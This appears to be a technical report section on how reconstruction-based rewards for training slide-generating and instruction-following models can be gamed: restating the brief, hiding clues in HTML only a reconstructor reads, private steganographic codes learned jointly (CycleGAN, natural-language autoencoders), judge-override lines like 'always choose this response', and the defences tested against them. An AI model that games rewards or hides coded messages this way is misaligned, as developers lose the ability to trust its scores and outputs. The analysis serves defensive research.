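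The slide authors estimate that each component that relies on a language model has random variation of about 0.10, and that combining the six components reduces this to 0.03. With $w$ for a component's weight, $\sigma$ for its random variation and $W$ for the total weight of 10, their formula is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{W}\sqrt{\sum_c w_c^2\sigma_c^2}$$

Three components have almost no random variation. The other three are the two design marks, weighted 1.5 each, and the reconstruction score, weighted 2. Their combined variation is $0.10 \times \sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2^2}\,/\,10$, or 0.029. The paper calls this an order of magnitude smaller than the variation in any single component, but it is about a third as large.

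The formula assumes that the errors are independent, so that a lucky mark on one component often offsets an unlucky mark on another. Errors that point in the same direction don't offset each other. If $b$ is a component's bias in favour of some kind of deck, the biases simply add up in proportion to their weights:

$$b_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_c w_c b_c$$

Suppose all three LLM-based components overrate decks in a certain house style by 0.10. The total bias is $0.10 \times (1.5 + 1.5 + 2)/10 = 0.05$, which is larger than the noise of 0.029. Averaging 100 scores per deck would cut the noise to 0.003 but leave the bias at 0.05, so GRPO would reward the house style more consistently.

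Components can also share a bias that doesn't come from a language model. The content and reconstruction components both reward words from the topic, so a deck that repeats those words scores higher on both, and averaging the two scores doesn't correct for this.

Low noise can make a score look more trustworthy than it is. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research on two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of human raters. The slide environment saves each score and reuses it for identical slides, which also makes scores repeatable without making them more accurate.

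Using several different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly, but less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

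$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

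A mixed panel helps with self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five judges from different families was less biased than its members, though some bias remained. A panel of reconstructors from different families should likewise dilute the advantage each has in recovering briefs from its own family's work. It would help less with charitable guesses, because models from every family have probably learned that a business deck is usually for executives.

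## How the reward can be gamed, and what limits it

Reconstructors and judges make systematic errors even when nobody tries to fool them, and training can teach a generator to exploit those errors. A generator can raise its reconstruction score without improving the work by restating the brief or adding clues that help only the reconstructor. If the generator and reconstructor train together, they can also develop a private code.

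### Restating the brief

In the earlier example, a single slide that restates the brief scored 0.87 under the slide reward's formula. FLIP has a similar weakness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that copying the instruction into a response is a possible attack. They tested a subtler version on RewardBench 2. For each prompt, they picked a bad response at random and inserted a sentence meant to raise its score. They used a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5-mini, against FLIP and commands such as "always choose this response" against the judges. They then measured how often each method still picked the good response.

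FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size, but it isn't necessarily the hardest to fool. Before the attack it was about 13 points ahead of the best kind of judge, so it could have lost more accuracy than the judges and still finished first. The judges and FLIP also faced different attacks. Wang and colleagues note that general-purpose models may have been trained to resist commands aimed at judges, but not attacks on FLIP. They leave defences to future work.

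They give several reasons why restatement should have a limited effect. Responses that begin by repeating the instruction are fairly rare, though some models write more of them than others, and a simple program can detect a verbatim copy. Responses that begin this way are also often good. The reconstructor also summarises the whole response. This last reason is convincing for a long answer with one restated sentence, but less so when the response is mostly restatement, since the reconstructor then has little else to go on.

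They also counted restatements in a model's answers to IFBench before and after training with FLIP:

| Type of restatement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3% | 35.3% |

Copying became less common and paraphrasing hardly changed, which is good evidence that FLIP doesn't quickly teach a model to restate its prompt. But the second column comes from step 400, when the model had trained on only about 9,600 prompts (24 per step). A longer run might end differently. The slide agent, for example, collapsed into reviewing empty decks only after step 200.

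### Clues that only the reconstructor uses

A restatement on the title slide is at least useful to a reader, but other clues aren't. The slide agent writes its slides in HTML, which can contain comments, descriptions of images and text in the same colour as the background. If the reconstructor reads this code, a generator could write "audience: board of directors" where the audience wouldn't see it. Neither of the 2026 papers reports this, but the slide generator that Pan and colleagues trained on layout measurements learned comparable tricks, such as covering empty areas with a texture.

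Visible text can serve the same purpose. In the first worked example, the cloud-cost deck lost 0.20 because the reconstructor wrote "reducing cloud costs" instead of "cutting cloud computing costs". A footer with the exact phrase on every slide would probably raise the total from 0.55 to 0.75, but a director would not find the deck any better. When the comparison function counts words, training can push a generator to repeat the brief's words even where others would read better.

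The comparison function also determines whether extra clues lower the reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this reward for image generators. The model LLaVA described each generated picture, and the reward was BERTScore *recall*, which measures how much of the prompt the description covers. Recall doesn't penalise a description for mentioning other things, so a picture could contain any number of clues without lowering its score. A picture with the prompt painted across it might score very well if LLaVA included those words in its description. F1 does penalise extra words in the reconstruction, but a clue that repeats the brief doesn't add any extra words.

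A developer could look for hidden clues by scoring each deck twice, once from its code and once from screenshots. If the score from the code is much higher, the code probably contains something that a reader can't see.

### Codes that two models learn together

The best-known private code comes from CycleGAN, the image-translation system mentioned earlier. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and another turned the map back into a photograph. Training rewarded realistic maps and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals. The reconstructions were suspiciously accurate, and in one case a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed the roof as solid grey.

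An ordinary map doesn't show roof colours or individual trees, so it can't contain enough information to restore the photograph. The first network had stored the missing details in variations too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, the reconstruction failed. It also failed after ordinary JPEG compression. The second network also adapted during training, needing an ever fainter signal to produce a chosen photograph.

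Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use text in place of the map. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the verbaliser, to describe another model's activations in English. They also trained a reconstructor to rebuild each activation from the description alone. The verbaliser's reward depends on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

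The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. So the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and added a KL penalty. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. They still think that enough optimisation would probably produce a hidden code.

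Their set-up also has a protection that a slide reward lacks. The descriptions are under 500 tokens, while the text behind an activation can be longer, so the verbaliser can't simply copy it all out, whereas a deck always has room for its brief.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

A description can be readable and still be false. In a follow-up experiment, researchers trained two of these autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, the first recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the second recovered 68%, even though 99.3% of the second one's statements were implausible, meaning untrue of the text. Reinforcement learning had also raised the first one's share of implausible statements from 79% to 92.4%.

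A few correct details may account for most of what the reconstructor recovered from the false summaries. Even Claude's false summaries almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. An autoencoder given only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which deals with the end of the text, recovered 67% of the variation. That paragraph was much like a title slide that conveys the whole brief, however bad the other slides are. The false statements may also have formed a private code, varying with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode.

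The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better: 64% of its claims about general themes were accurate, though only 24% of its claims about details were. To reduce false details, another researcher changed the reward for an autoencoder on Qwen 3.6-27B to include a check that the names and numbers in a description also appeared in the original text. The share that did rose from 12% to 42%, and reconstruction improved very slightly. More truthful descriptions could evidently support reconstruction just as well, but the original reward did not favor them.

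Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, which even an incorrect description can do. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. The mutual information argument led to the same conclusion for slide decks.

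Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, detected private codes more directly. The texts came from templates with slots to fill, so Dingeto knew which statements about them were true. Dingeto then changed one statement at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. If the reconstruction depends on a false statement, the two models may be using it as a code, as if "a red door" meant that the hero was a sailor. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training.

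Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbaliser's output. The coded statements had affected the reconstruction 53–89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but did so only 8–23% of the time with the new one. True statements kept their effect, which they would not have done if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

### What freezing the reconstructor prevents

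The reconstructors in the two 2026 papers don't learn during training, so they can't develop a code together with the generator. It also helps that a developer can read the reconstructed brief, compare it with the real one, and look through the deck for the evidence behind it. A rebuilt activation is a long list of numbers that nobody can check by eye.

Neither protection is complete, and a generator can still learn to exploit a frozen model's quirks. Chu and colleagues found that they could invisibly alter almost any map so that the trained second network turned it into a photograph of their choice. That network was unusually easy to exploit because joint training had made it sensitive to faint signals and the researchers could use its gradients. GRPO has no access to the reconstructor's gradients, so a frozen language model should be harder to exploit. In Dingeto's tests, however, an adversary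 that only edited the descriptions avoided about 87% of the penalty that the reconstruction score would otherwise have imposed for a lie.

A readable reconstructed brief doesn't guarantee a sensible deck, since an odd phrase on a slide can lead the reconstructor to an ordinary brief. Freezing the reconstructor doesn't prevent a deck from restating the brief, because restating it requires no code shared with the reconstructor.

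### Defences, tested and proposed

Most of the evidence for defences comes from related methods:

| Defence | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Removing titles and restatements before scoring | hiding names in a search agent's queries | doing the same for slide decks |
| Reconstructors from several model families | swapping in an independent reconstructor to expose codes | training on scores from a mixed panel |
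| A penalty for drifting from the starting model | its effect on slides with a layout reward | its effect with FLIP or the slide reward |
| Human spot checks | human ratings after training | regular checks during training |
| Rubrics and executable checks | training on them together with a judge's overall mark | whether they stop a generator gaming a reconstruction score |

**Removing restatements.** An and colleagues' search agent was about six points more accurate when the reconstructor couldn't see the names in its queries. For a deck, a program could delete the title slide and any sentence that shares most of its words with the brief. A paraphrase would get past this filter, but a stricter filter that removed, for example, every mention of cloud costs would make even an excellent deck hard to identify.

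A gentler option is to score the deck with and without its title slide. Suppose two decks score 0.80 with the title. If one falls to 0.75 without it and the other to 0.25, only the first deck's content supports its title.

A developer could have a panel of independent models reconstruct the brief and reward the lowest score, so that a trick would have to work on every model. Dingeto's swap is the best evidence for using independent models, but it shows only that they can detect a code, and training with them may not prevent one. Some tricks might also work on the whole panel. In research on ordinary judges, a model that learned to write instructions to please one judge also raised scores from judges not used in its training. Nor does a panel help when the work restates the brief, for example in its title, because every model can read the restatement.

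**Staying close to the starting model.** A KL penalty with strength $\beta$ changes the reward for an output $y$ to

$$R' = R - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model it started from. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, and Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam list the penalty as future work, along with smaller rewards for repeated reviews and stopping early once the reward levels off. Pan and colleagues did use one, and their slides became less varied without it.

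The penalty works best against behaviour that the starting model rarely shows. If a trick appears in a share $p$ of the starting model's outputs, using it every time incurs an average penalty of at least $\beta \log(1/p)$. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty for a trick that initially appears in one output in 1,000 is about 0.35, which would cancel most of what the trick could gain. But before training, the model that Wang and colleagues used already paraphrased the prompt in 34% of its IFBench answers, so the penalty for doing so every time would be only about 0.05. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing garbled text than restatement.

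**Human spot checks.** Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also propose adding human feedback, without saying how. A small sample can reveal a common trick. If 5% of decks contain one and a checker would recognise it, reading 50 random decks finds at least one case 92% of the time. If only 1% contain it, the chance is about 40%, so it makes sense to read some of the highest-scoring decks as well. Human readers will still miss some tricks. Nobody would have found CycleGAN's signal by looking at the maps, but compressing them exposed it. The equivalent test for a deck would be to paraphrase its text and score it again.

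**Rubrics and executable checks.** Several groups, including Gunjal and colleagues in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have used rubrics as the reward for tasks without a checkable answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds programs to the rubric. Before training, language models read each prompt and write a weighted list of criteria, plus code for any rule a program can test, such as a word limit. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and gives the response an overall mark out of ten. The reward is a weighted average of the rubric score, the overall mark and the share of coded rules the response satisfies.

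The parts were tested separately by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The model averaged 40.3 on three benchmarks before training. It averaged 47.8 after training with the rubric and the overall mark, and 49.9 when the reward also included the coded rules. Such rules can cover constraints that a reconstructor tends to miss, like the ban on the letter "u".

The programs can't check whether a claim is true or an argument is sound, so a judge still has to assess both, with all its biases. Weng and colleagues' reward doesn't include a reconstruction score, so their results don't show how well the programs would work with one.

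*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) describes rules for the same four layout faults that Pan and colleagues measured, plus one for font readability. A font check might catch a clue in tiny type, but it wouldn't flag a legible footer that repeats the brief.

### A minimum score or a weighted sum

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed average doesn't resolve severe disagreements between the scores. The slide reward, which is also a weighted average, has the same problem. A deck can make up for a poor score on one component with a high score on another. The alternative is to treat reconstruction as a minimum requirement. With $s$ for the reconstruction score, $q$ for quality on everything else and $t$ for the threshold, the reward becomes

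$$R = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } s \ge t \\ 0 & \text{if } s < t \end{cases}$$

Here are three decks for the cloud-cost brief, with invented scores. The weighted sum gives reconstruction a weight of 0.2, as the slide reward does, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Deck | Reconstruction | Other quality | Weighted sum | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful analysis of cloud costs | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
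| The same analysis, with the brief repeated on every slide | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Polished deck about layoffs | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the decks in exactly the wrong order. Repeating the brief gains 0.07 through the reconstruction score and loses only 0.04 in quality, so training would encourage it. The deck about layoffs comes first because its polish outweighs its irrelevance. With the threshold, the layoffs deck gets nothing, and repeating the brief gains nothing because the careful deck already passes without it. The threshold also makes better use of the reconstruction score, since a low score is stronger evidence of bad work than a high score is of good work.

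A threshold removes the incentive to keep restating the brief once a deck has passed, but it doesn't detect restatement. The single slide that scored 0.87 would pass easily, and the other checks would have to reject it.

The threshold also makes random variation matter more for decks that score near the cut-off. Suppose the reconstruction score varies by 0.10, as Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam estimate. If the variation follows a bell curve, the careful deck, whose true score is 0.60, would fall below 0.5 about one time in six and receive no reward. Averaging four independent reconstructions would reduce the variation to 0.05 and the failure rate to about 2%. If every deck in a group fails, they all score zero and give GRPO no training signal, so a high threshold could stall training at the start.

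No single cut-off suits every brief. FLIP gave the good answer about the atomic bomb only 0.341, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected it. A developer could set each brief's cut-off a little above its no-artefact baseline, or at a level that most of the starting model's on-topic answers reach.

Neither of the 2026 papers tests a threshold in training. The closest test is an optional filtering step in which Shen and colleagues discarded the pairs with the worst reconstructions, with mixed results.
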